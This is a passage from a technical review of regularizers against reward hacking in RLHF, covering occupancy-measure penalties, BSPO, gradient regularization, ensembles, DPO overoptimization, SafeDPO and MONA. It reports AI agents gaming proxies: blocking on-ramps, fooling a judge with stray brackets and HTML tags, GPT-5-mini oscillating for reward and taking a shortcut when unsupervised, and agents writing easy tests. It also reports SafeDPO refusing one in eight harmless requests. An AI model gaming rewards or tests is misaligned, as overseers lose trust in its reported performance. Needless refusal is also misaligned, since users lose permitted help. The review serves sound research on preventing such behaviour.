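| 4,000 | −4.27 | 2.03 |

Both runs follow the same curve, so comparing them at an equal number of steps doesn't show whether the regularizer changes the frontier. After 1,000 steps, the regularizer appears harmful. After 2,000, it appears to prevent overoptimization, and a researcher who stopped there would report that it raised the gold reward by half. By 4,000 steps, the regularized run is declining too.

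A better protocol starts by deriving the optimum of the regularized objective, where the mathematics allows it, to show where unlimited training would lead. If the regularizer doesn't change the optimum of the plain reward, any benefit must come from the path that training takes, and enough further training could undo it. If the optimum does change, the researcher still has to ask whether the new one is better and whether a realistic training run gets near it.

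Training should then continue well past the usual stopping point. A gold reward that peaks late and then falls indicates that the regularizer delayed overoptimization. A gold reward that levels off shows that the run has settled, but perhaps at a point that an unregularized run also passes through. Stopping an unregularized run at the same distance from the reference policy tests this. If the gold rewards match, the regularizer works like early stopping. If the regularized run scores higher, the regularizer has raised the gold reward achievable at that distance. The result may depend on how distance is measured, so if the regularizer is built on one divergence, the comparison should be repeated with another.

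Testing a regularizer at many coefficients produces a curve instead of a single point and shows how wide the useful range of coefficients is. The width matters because a developer who sees only the proxy reward can't locate a narrow range.

Repeating the experiment with a stronger optimiser, such as a larger policy or many more samples and updates, tests whether the regularizer removed the exploits or only made them hard to find. If it only made them hard to find, the benefit will shrink as the optimiser improves.

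The gold reward has to stay out of training, including the choice of coefficient and stopping point. Otherwise the experiment measures how well a method works for a developer who already has the gold reward and could train on it directly.

### A penalty on the states a policy visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that some base policy visits. The base policy serves as the reference policy. Outside the region it visits, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

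Their objective is

expected proxy reward − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The occupancy measure μ gives the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking each action in each state. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the new policy's average of the ratio μ_π/μ_base, minus 1.

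The coefficient follows from a short argument. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy changes, its average error can rise by at most √χ², by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) √χ²].

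If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is provably better than the base policy. The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes reaches, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a wholly new strategy.

This objective compares the two policies' occupancy measures, while the usual KL penalty compares their choices of action at each step. Its penalty also rises more steeply. Suppose an agent meets a door at the start of a long task, the base policy goes through it once in 1,000 episodes, and the new policy always does. At every other step the two policies act alike. The KL penalty is 6.9 nats at the door and zero afterward, which averages 0.0069 nats per step over 1,000 steps. But the agent now spends nearly all its time in states where the base policy spent 0.1% of its time, so the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy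 measures is about 1,000. If the grading script is behind the door, only the divergence between occupancy measures reflects the size of the change. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

A one-step example shows the effect of the steeper penalty. With only one step, the occupancy measure is the distribution of responses. The base policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10, but only the good answer earns gold reward. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.84. Under the KL penalty, the optimum multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. Under the chi-squared penalty, the multiplier rises linearly with the score and is zero below a cut-off.

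| Policy | Poor | Good | Exploit | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| KL penalty, best coefficient for gold reward | 38.5% | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| KL penalty, coefficient that matches the last row's distance | 29.1% | 51.8% | 19.1% | 0.87 |
| Chi-squared penalty, recommended λ | 0% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.87 |

In this example, the chi-squared regularizer raises the frontier. At the same KL distance, its optimum gives the good answer 93% of the time, compared with 52% for the KL optimum. No KL coefficient gets above 57%, because any coefficient small enough to make the poor answers rare also makes the exploit common.

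It is also fragile. The theory recommends λ = 0.54σ here, and anything between about 0.49σ and σ works well. Above σ the policy stays at the base policy, and below 0.49σ the optimum consists only of exploits. The recommended value depends on the correlation r, which depends on the true reward that the developer doesn't have. A developer who estimated r at 0.88 instead of 0.84 would set λ below the 0.49σ threshold.

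The chi-squared divergence also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed case described earlier, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the error threshold t grows, but the chi-squared divergence is roughly 100t. If the proxy reward has finite variance under the base policy, no policy can gain much proxy reward while its chi-squared divergence stays negligible.

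Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in long tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a second network that distinguishes the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of μ_π/μ_base, and they subtract a term computed from it from the reward. PPO then runs as usual, so the method fits into an existing training loop but requires training one more network.

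They tested the method in simulators of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a chat model. Each figure below is the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient, and higher is better. For the chat model, the occupancy measure and the response distribution are the same, so its row compares only the two divergences.

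| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

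Without a penalty, the autonomous cars in the traffic simulator blocked the motorway on-ramps. This raised average speed, the proxy, because traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The insulin task shows most clearly why the states a policy reaches matter. Each cheaper dose was close to the base policy's dose, but together the doses led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range, and policies trained with the penalty on actions never outperformed the base policy.

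Most of the gain on that task comes from measuring occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato gridworld (9.17 against 6.86). For chat, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, so there is little evidence that chi-squared helps today's chat training.

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee, swept the coefficient and repeated each run with five random seeds. However, their main comparison uses each method's best coefficient, chosen by true reward, without matching the methods' distances from the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that no developer could use true reward to choose the coefficient in practice. They also found that policies trained with the original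 method still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached, because the discriminator received too few updates in each round to recognise them. More updates sharply reduced these visits. A regularizer with a sound theoretical optimum can therefore still allow such visits if the network that enforces it is undertrained, and a stronger optimiser would be more likely to find this weakness.

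### Ruling out tokens the reward model has never seen

*Behavior-supported policy optimization* (BSPO), the method introduced in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, draws its boundary around the reward model's training data instead of the reference policy. Write p_data(a | s) for the probability of token a after text s in that data. The method replaces the usual estimate of future reward with

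Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] if p_data(a | s) > 0,

Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise,

where Q_min is the lowest value that any sequence of rewards could have. One unsupported token therefore makes a continuation look as bad as possible, and supported tokens carry no direct penalty.

BSPO's optimum is the policy with the highest proxy reward among all policies that use only supported tokens, and BSPO's developers prove that idealised training improves steadily until it reaches that policy. In the example with the poor answer, the good answer and the exploit, the optimum gives the good answer every time if the exploit needs a token that the data lacks. Otherwise it gives the exploit every time, because BSPO does not limit optimisation of the proxy reward among supported tokens.

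To estimate p_data, the developers keep the reward model's original language-modelling output alongside its score and train both together, which adds almost no memory or computing time. A language model gives every token some probability, so an implementation needs a cut-off below which a token counts as unsupported. The change affects the targets of the network that predicts future reward, so it fits easily into a PPO loop, but GRPO has no such network.

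The boundary between supported and unsupported tokens does track the proxy's accuracy. The developers paired responses from training runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. When the new response contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which response was better 75.91% of the time. When it contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

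The main experiment used a gold reward model, trained from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs, to relabel 30,000 pairs. Proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model was then optimized against each proxy with BSPO and five other methods, including plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and two kinds of reward-model ensemble. Most of the other methods overoptimized. BSPO raised the gold reward with all three proxies and reached the highest gold reward of any method. When the other methods overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply, but it stayed low under BSPO.

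In the sweep over KL coefficients described earlier, BSPO avoided overoptimization at distances from the initial model where the penalised runs were already losing gold reward. This result, the derived optimum, and the use of a gold model excluded from the policy's reward give BSPO the clearest claim among language-model regularizers to have raised the frontier. But its gold reward was still trending upward during training, so the experiments don't establish that it would level off rather than fall later. Varying the size of the proxy also doesn't replace a test with a stronger policy optimiser, which would search harder for exploits made entirely of supported tokens.

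BSPO also assumes that the reward model is reliable on its own training data. Some prompts may have no supported response, a case the paper does not resolve.

### Steering towards flat regions of the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* draws no boundary. The idea behind it is that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the response makes the score collapse. An LLM judge might accept a wrong answer only if it comes with one odd arrangement of brackets, for example. Training should therefore prefer policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. The objective is

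J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the expected proxy reward and γ here for the strength of the penalty. To compute the update, the code takes the ordinary gradient, nudges the parameters a small step along it, takes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference between the two.

Gradient regularization does not change the optimum. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. At the policy with the highest proxy reward, the gradient is zero, or approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The penalty therefore takes nothing from that policy's score and can't raise any other's, so the same policy still scores highest. Gradient regularization can only affect the path training takes and where it stops, and unlimited training with a perfect optimiser would end at the same exploit.

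The same paper studies a second method with the same property. Reference resets use an ordinary KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. Each round, trained to its optimum, multiplies the previous distribution by exp(r/β). After k rounds the result is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

which is the optimum of a single KL penalty with coefficient β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should thus lead to the same place as one long run at β = 0.06.

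The paper compares both runs on a summarization task, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a separate 8-billion-parameter gold model. After about 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed KL coefficient in a sweep matched the resets in a plot of gold reward against KL distance. Lowering β on a schedule that gave each round the same theoretical optimum as the resets helped but didn't close the gap.

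This is good evidence that resets raise the frontier without changing the optimum, and it shows how little can be inferred from the optimum about runs of realistic length. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient norm falls only after the reward has stopped rising, so training past that point before each reset moves the policy to a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. In their measurements, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the reward and the reward model's error did fall together. In three of four comparisons, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary. For the smallest Pythia model, that share rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it barely changed (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

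The evidence for explicit gradient regularization is broader but less well controlled. The table shows win rates against reference answers on a set of general instructions, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with a small language model as judge.

| Setting | Before training | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B model | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
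| Instructions, 1.5B model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B model | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with LLM judge, 0.5B model | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with LLM judge, 1.5B model | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, unregularized training nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. In the smaller model's runs, the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score climbed while true accuracy fell, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. A developer could watch for a rising gradient norm without access to the true reward.

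The instruction results don't satisfy the protocol. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preference labels for the reward model and judged the final answers, so the gold measure was not independent of training. The runs also stopped early. The mathematics results use a proper hidden measure, the correct answers. However, the researchers reused regularizer settings from other experiments without tuning them, and a better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap. They varied the strength of gradient regularization in the instruction task and found a predictable response. They did not try a much stronger optimizer, which is the most important test for a method that doesn't change the optimum.

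The explanation also calls for caution because the theory assumes continuous actions and a policy with a bell-shaped distribution, neither of which describes a language model. The version of the algorithm closest to the theory draws fresh responses after the nudge, while another version reuses the earlier responses and takes less compute. In a small comparison with one run per setting, the best result was 53.0% with fresh responses and 58.4% with reused ones.

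The paper also grants that gradient regularization might favour flat regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that consistently scores longer answers higher seems to have this kind of error, since adding one more sentence changes the score only slightly. Gradient regularization would then not steer the policy away from it.

The method adds little time to training. In one set-up, it lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The researchers present it as a full replacement for the KL penalty, aimed at developers who have dropped regularization because the KL penalty slowed their runs.

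### Several reward models at once

An older approach makes the reward estimate more conservative and keeps the same distance measure. The developer trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores as the policy's reward, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If one model overrates an exploit and the others don't, the exploit loses its advantage.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models changes the optimum, but only where the models disagree. Suppose four models score ordinary answers 1 and score an exploit 10, 9, 8 and −1. The exploit's lowest score is −1, so ordinary answers now score higher. If the fourth model instead scores the exploit 9, its lowest score is 8 and it is still the best response. If each of the four models independently overrated a tenth of all responses, all four would overrate only one response in 10,000. But models that learn from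 the same data don't err independently, and training pushes the policy towards the errors they share.

Coste and colleagues had encouraging results with ensembles in 2023, as described above, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles fall short because, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* recounts, all the reward models can overestimate the same unfamiliar responses. Later researchers reduced the compute that ensembles need, for example by averaging the models' weights into one network, but averaging doesn't add information about unfamiliar text. In BSPO's experiments, policies trained against ensembles of four still overoptimized as they moved onto text that the reward models had not seen. Liu and colleagues likewise found that an ensemble brought only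 a limited gain in true reward over the reference policy. Since an ensemble only improves the score, a developer could combine it with any of the penalties above.

### Whether limiting distance is the wrong remedy

Like the KL penalty, all these distance penalties are open to the objection that the policy still maximises a faulty reward, only in a smaller region. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that such limits suppress worthwhile improvements and hide the question of what the objective should be. It instead treats the proxy scores as uncertain. For each prompt, an imagined adversary may alter the scores by up to a total of δ. Training then minimises the policy's worst-case regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy for the altered scores.

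For a policy that gives response i with probability π_i and proxy score r_i, the worst-case regret is

δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i.

The adversary uses its whole budget on one high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. If two responses score 2 and 1 and the budget is 4, the policy that minimises worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring one 62.5% of the time. Standard robust optimisation, which maximises worst-case reward, would split evenly between them and so ignore the proxy's ranking. In training, the correction is a bonus added to a GRPO-style reward.

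On one benchmark, the gold reward peaked at 0.79 under standard robust optimisation, 1.20 under PPO, 1.27 under GRPO and 1.43 under the regret method. Stopping the GRPO run at the best moment would have given only 1.27, so the regret method reached a reward that early stopping could not, at least on this benchmark.

But the objection is weaker than it sounds. The regret method also relies on the proxy's ranking of responses, which its hedging leaves unchanged. The response with the highest proxy score, even if it is an exploit, remains at least as likely as any other. As δ grows, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over responses, which describes what people want no better than the reference policy does. The method's dynamic version also uses the KL divergence to set δ, so it still uses distance to determine how far to trust the reward.

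The contrast between correcting the reward and limiting distance can also disappear altogether. Liu and colleagues asked which policy does best against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. After rescaling, and with G for the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, the answer is the policy that maximises

r G − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²).

This is a chi-squared penalty, close to the one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. Replacing the wrong reward with a pessimistic one amounts to limiting the distance from the base policy, provided that uncertainty about the reward grows with that distance.

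So a limit on distance can raise the frontier if its shape matches the region where the reward is accurate. The example with the poor answer, the good answer and the exploit shows this in theory, and the BSPO runs suggest it for language models. The objection still holds for errors inside that region. For example, if the preference data rewards flattery, no boundary around that data will stop the policy from learning to flatter.

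### When the starting model already games the reward

The experiments above start from a reference policy that behaves tolerably and aim to preserve its good behavior. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an agent's reference policy behaves tolerably. Çağatan and Zhao converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments that includes the tomato task, into text for language models. Each environment relevant here has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

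Models gamed the observed reward before any training on the task. In one environment, a supervisor who punishes a shortcut is sometimes absent. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden reward, because it took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. In a version of the boat race, it stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, and its written reasoning included a remark that it was oscillating.

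A good hidden score could also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on a test of whether an agent accepts interruption. Its transcripts show that it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it. An experimenter who looked only at the hidden score would have concluded that the model accepted interruption.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between the two rewards. The gap persisted despite larger models, finer assignment of credit to individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and changes to the entropy bonus. Their explanation is that the models start out competent enough to find a locally rewarding routine at once, and settle into it before they come across the safer one.

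These are standard remedies for poor exploration. The study does not test chi-squared penalties, BSPO or gradient regularization, but it does reveal that the chi-squared penalty depends on exploits being uncommon under the base policy. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues used a purpose-built base policy, and their penalty raised its true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. If the base policy were instead a language model that already exploits its environment often, the penalty would do little to discourage exploits and would heavily penalize safe behaviour that the model rarely shows. A developer would have to measure how often the starting model exploits the task before deciding to keep a policy close to it.

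## Direct preference optimization: new training code with the old optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning loop, but in the ideal case it reaches the same policy as a loop with a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler, less compute-intensive way to train on human preferences, and the method soon became popular for that reason.

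### Deriving the loss

When engineers train a reward model on human comparisons, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response a to response b depends only on the difference in reward:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 means people prefer response *a* 50% of the time, and a difference of 1 means they prefer it 73% of the time. The reward model learns the scores that make the observed preferences most probable.

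DPO merges this stage with the reinforcement learning that normally follows it. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, as derived earlier, r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its own optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it:

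P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log [π*(a) / π_ref(a)] − β log [π*(b) / π_ref(b)]).

The reward has disappeared, and training can fit the policy directly to the preferences. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]).

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and the reference policy produces them equally often. A reward model would score A 1 point higher than B, and with β = 0.5 the optimum of the penalised loop multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(0.5 × the log odds of A over B) equals 0.73. That happens at log odds of 2, which is again odds of about 7.4.

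DPO reuses almost none of the loop's code. A DPO step takes a stored pair of responses, computes the probability of each under the policy and the frozen reference policy, and updates the policy by ordinary supervised learning. It generates no responses, calls no reward model and computes no advantages. The update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and it is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly.

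In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling setting. But Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in one run and asked whether it was a form of overoptimization.

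### When the two optima differ

The equivalence holds only if the policy can represent every distribution over responses. Real networks can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can lower the true reward in this case, even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data.

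In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy initially gives each with probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first probability lowers the second. Almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Because people prefer the first, DPO raises its probability and therefore lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. With β = 2, the probabilities become about 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. Maximising the true reward with the same KL penalty and one-parameter policy would give probabilities of 23%, 45% and 32%, for an average reward of 2.13.

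A language model is much more flexible than a policy with one parameter, so we can't infer from the example how large the effect is in practice. But the example does show that the policy DPO learns can depend on which pairs people compared, which wouldn't affect the result of a loop with an accurate reward model.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* showed in 2024 that DPO policies can still over-optimise, even though DPO trains no separate reward model for them to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with differently shaped losses. They ran each method with seven values of β to produce policies at a range of KL distances from the reference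 policy. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they then measured how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with small values of β often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and their win rate then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model degraded almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly degraded at all. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about equally well. DPO and SLiC policies that ranked the preference pairs more accurately didn't write noticeably better summaries, so a developer couldn't use ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training.

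The researchers explain that too many different policies minimise the loss. Suppose people are evenly split between responses A and B, and the reference policy gives A, B and a third response, C, equally often, but C appears in no comparison. The loss depends only on the relative odds of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B 49% each and C 2% has the lowest possible loss, and so does one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. The second policy is the penalised optimum for a reward function that rates C very highly, and no comparison in the data contradicts that reward function.

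A separate reward model trained on this data would also have to extrapolate to score C. But a penalised loop would sample C as it became common and penalise the policy for the shift. DPO doesn't sample from the current policy. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses often fall, and the lost probability must go to responses that nobody compared.

These results are two years old and come from small models, but later work has confirmed the problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the proposed fixes peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The exception was χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

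They trace the problem to the way DPO limits distance from the reference policy. When the two policies are close, the loss contains an approximate penalty on the squared difference between the two log ratios. If the responses came from the current policy, this penalty would push in the same direction as the KL penalty. With stored responses, it restrains the policy only on those responses, and less so as the policy moves away. To fix this, they weight each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce its responses, compared with the reference policy, and cap the weight. They acknowledge that under weak regularization this works much like early stopping, because the stored responses become improbable and the updates shrink. But stopping early isn't the only benefit, since with β = 0.1 the weighted method moved farther from the reference policy than the other methods and reached a higher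 win rate.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, still describe overoptimization as a well-known weakness of DPO. They attribute it to treating an estimated reward as exact, which the loop that DPO replaced also does. Their method trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. It improved on ordinary DPO in models of up to 34 billion parameters. The proof that it avoids overoptimization covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses and no neural network.

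So DPO has the same optimum as before, and the same problem. It was not designed as a safety method, but its derivation can also start from a different objective.

### SafeDPO: a small edit that changes the optimum

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the usual penalised reward and add a hard constraint that the policy must never produce an unsafe response. The optimum becomes

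π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe,

where Z now sums over safe responses only. The relative odds of any two safe responses are the same as before. The KL penalty alone keeps an overrated exploit rare only when β is large enough. If the exploit counts as unsafe, its probability at the new optimum is zero for every β.

The training code hardly changes. Each response in the dataset needs a safe or unsafe label, and a short function edits the pairs before ordinary DPO begins. If the preferred response is safe, the function leaves the pair unchanged. If only the rejected response is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair.

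The one new hyperparameter, Δ, widens the gap between the two responses needed to reach a given loss when one is safe and the other is not. Like potential-based shaping, it changes how training reaches the optimum but not the optimum itself, where that gap is already infinite. The share of safe responses stayed high for every Δ from 0 to 20, but a Δ of 50 made the model less helpful.

The proof replaces the constraint with a penalty of C on every unsafe response and lets C grow. It assumes that rewards lie within a fixed range and that, for every prompt, the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum total probability δ. At the optimum, the ratio of unsafe to safe probability is then at most

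[(1 − δ)/δ] × exp[(r_max − r_min − C)/β].

Suppose only 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are safe, rewards span 10 points and β = 1. A penalty of 20 on unsafe responses limits the ratio of unsafe to safe responses to about 0.45%, and a penalty of 30 limits it to about two in ten million. Kim and colleagues consider the assumption about safe responses mild because a model can always refuse.

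DPO itself makes harder assumptions, namely that the safety labels are right, the policy is flexible enough, and the comparisons cover the possible responses. No dataset covers every possible response. An unsafe response that appears in no pair is in the same position as response C above, and only the network's tendency to generalise from similar examples keeps it rare.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 labelled pairs. In the table, helpfulness is scored by a separate reward model, on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness preferences gets 10. A separate cost model classifies responses as safe or unsafe. The last two columns come from XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

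| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses | Safe on XSTest's unsafe prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 10.0 | 38.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 9.0 | 50.5% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 1.0 | 76.8% | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 4.9 | 97.2% | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that removing the bad examples helped only a little, so most of SafeDPO's gain comes from using unsafe responses as examples of what to avoid. The last column shows the alignment tax, with SafeDPO wholly or partly refusing about one in eight harmless requests.

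Human raters also judged two responses to each of 100 questions. They marked 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses as safe, compared with 43% for the starting model, but the share they found helpful fell from 86.8% to 49.9%. Part of that fall is intended. The raters had to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a refusal to explain how to hide the abuse of a pet counted as unhelpful. They still found nearly 6% of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, so the real run fell short of the theoretical optimum, which contains no unsafe responses.

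SafeRLHF, a 2023 method that trains separate reward and cost models and then runs PPO, did almost as well with the raters, at 93.2% safe and 49.7% helpful. It is also a clear case of overoptimization. A reward model much like the one it was trained against scored it 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3, but this advantage disappeared with independent judges.

The penalty in the SafeDPO proof could also be added to an ordinary PPO loop as a drop-in change. An engineer would subtract C from the reward whenever a safety classifier flagged a response. With an accurate classifier, the optimum would approach SafeDPO's as C grew. Developers can therefore pursue either the old optimum or the constrained one with or without the loop, so the amount of code that changes is a poor guide to whether the optimum has changed. The choice of code matters more for how training goes wrong. In the loop,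 the policy can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. SafeDPO gives the policy no classifier to exploit, but it never checks the new responses the policy learns to write.

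## MONA: shortening the optimisation horizon and adding approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. It requires changing only a few lines of existing training code, but its optimum can be very different from that of the original objective. DPO, by contrast, keeps the original optimum but needs new training code.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA at Google DeepMind. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. This fails if the agent's plans are too unfamiliar for anyone to notice what is wrong with them. MONA is meant to train agents that have no incentive to learn bad plans, whether or not anyone could detect them.

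### Hacking in one step and hacking over several

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as a chatbot flattering its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and then the program they will check. Easy tests earn little by themselves, and a broken program would fail good tests, but a broken program can pass easy tests and get a high reward.

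MONA does not address single-step hacking, so the case for it depends on that being the lesser problem. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that it is in *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation. Over many steps, the agent can tamper with the tools that will judge it later, or reach situations so unfamiliar that people no longer know what a good action looks like. Developers can also limit how much harm one step can do by choosing its size.

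These reasons hold only if the steps are small enough. A single step in which an agent works unsupervised for a week could be as hard to evaluate as a long series of short ones.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s_i should choose the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …],

which is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval term:

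r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a trained model or a set of written rules. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, but the approval takes later steps into account, so the agent can still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer can recognise how each step helps.

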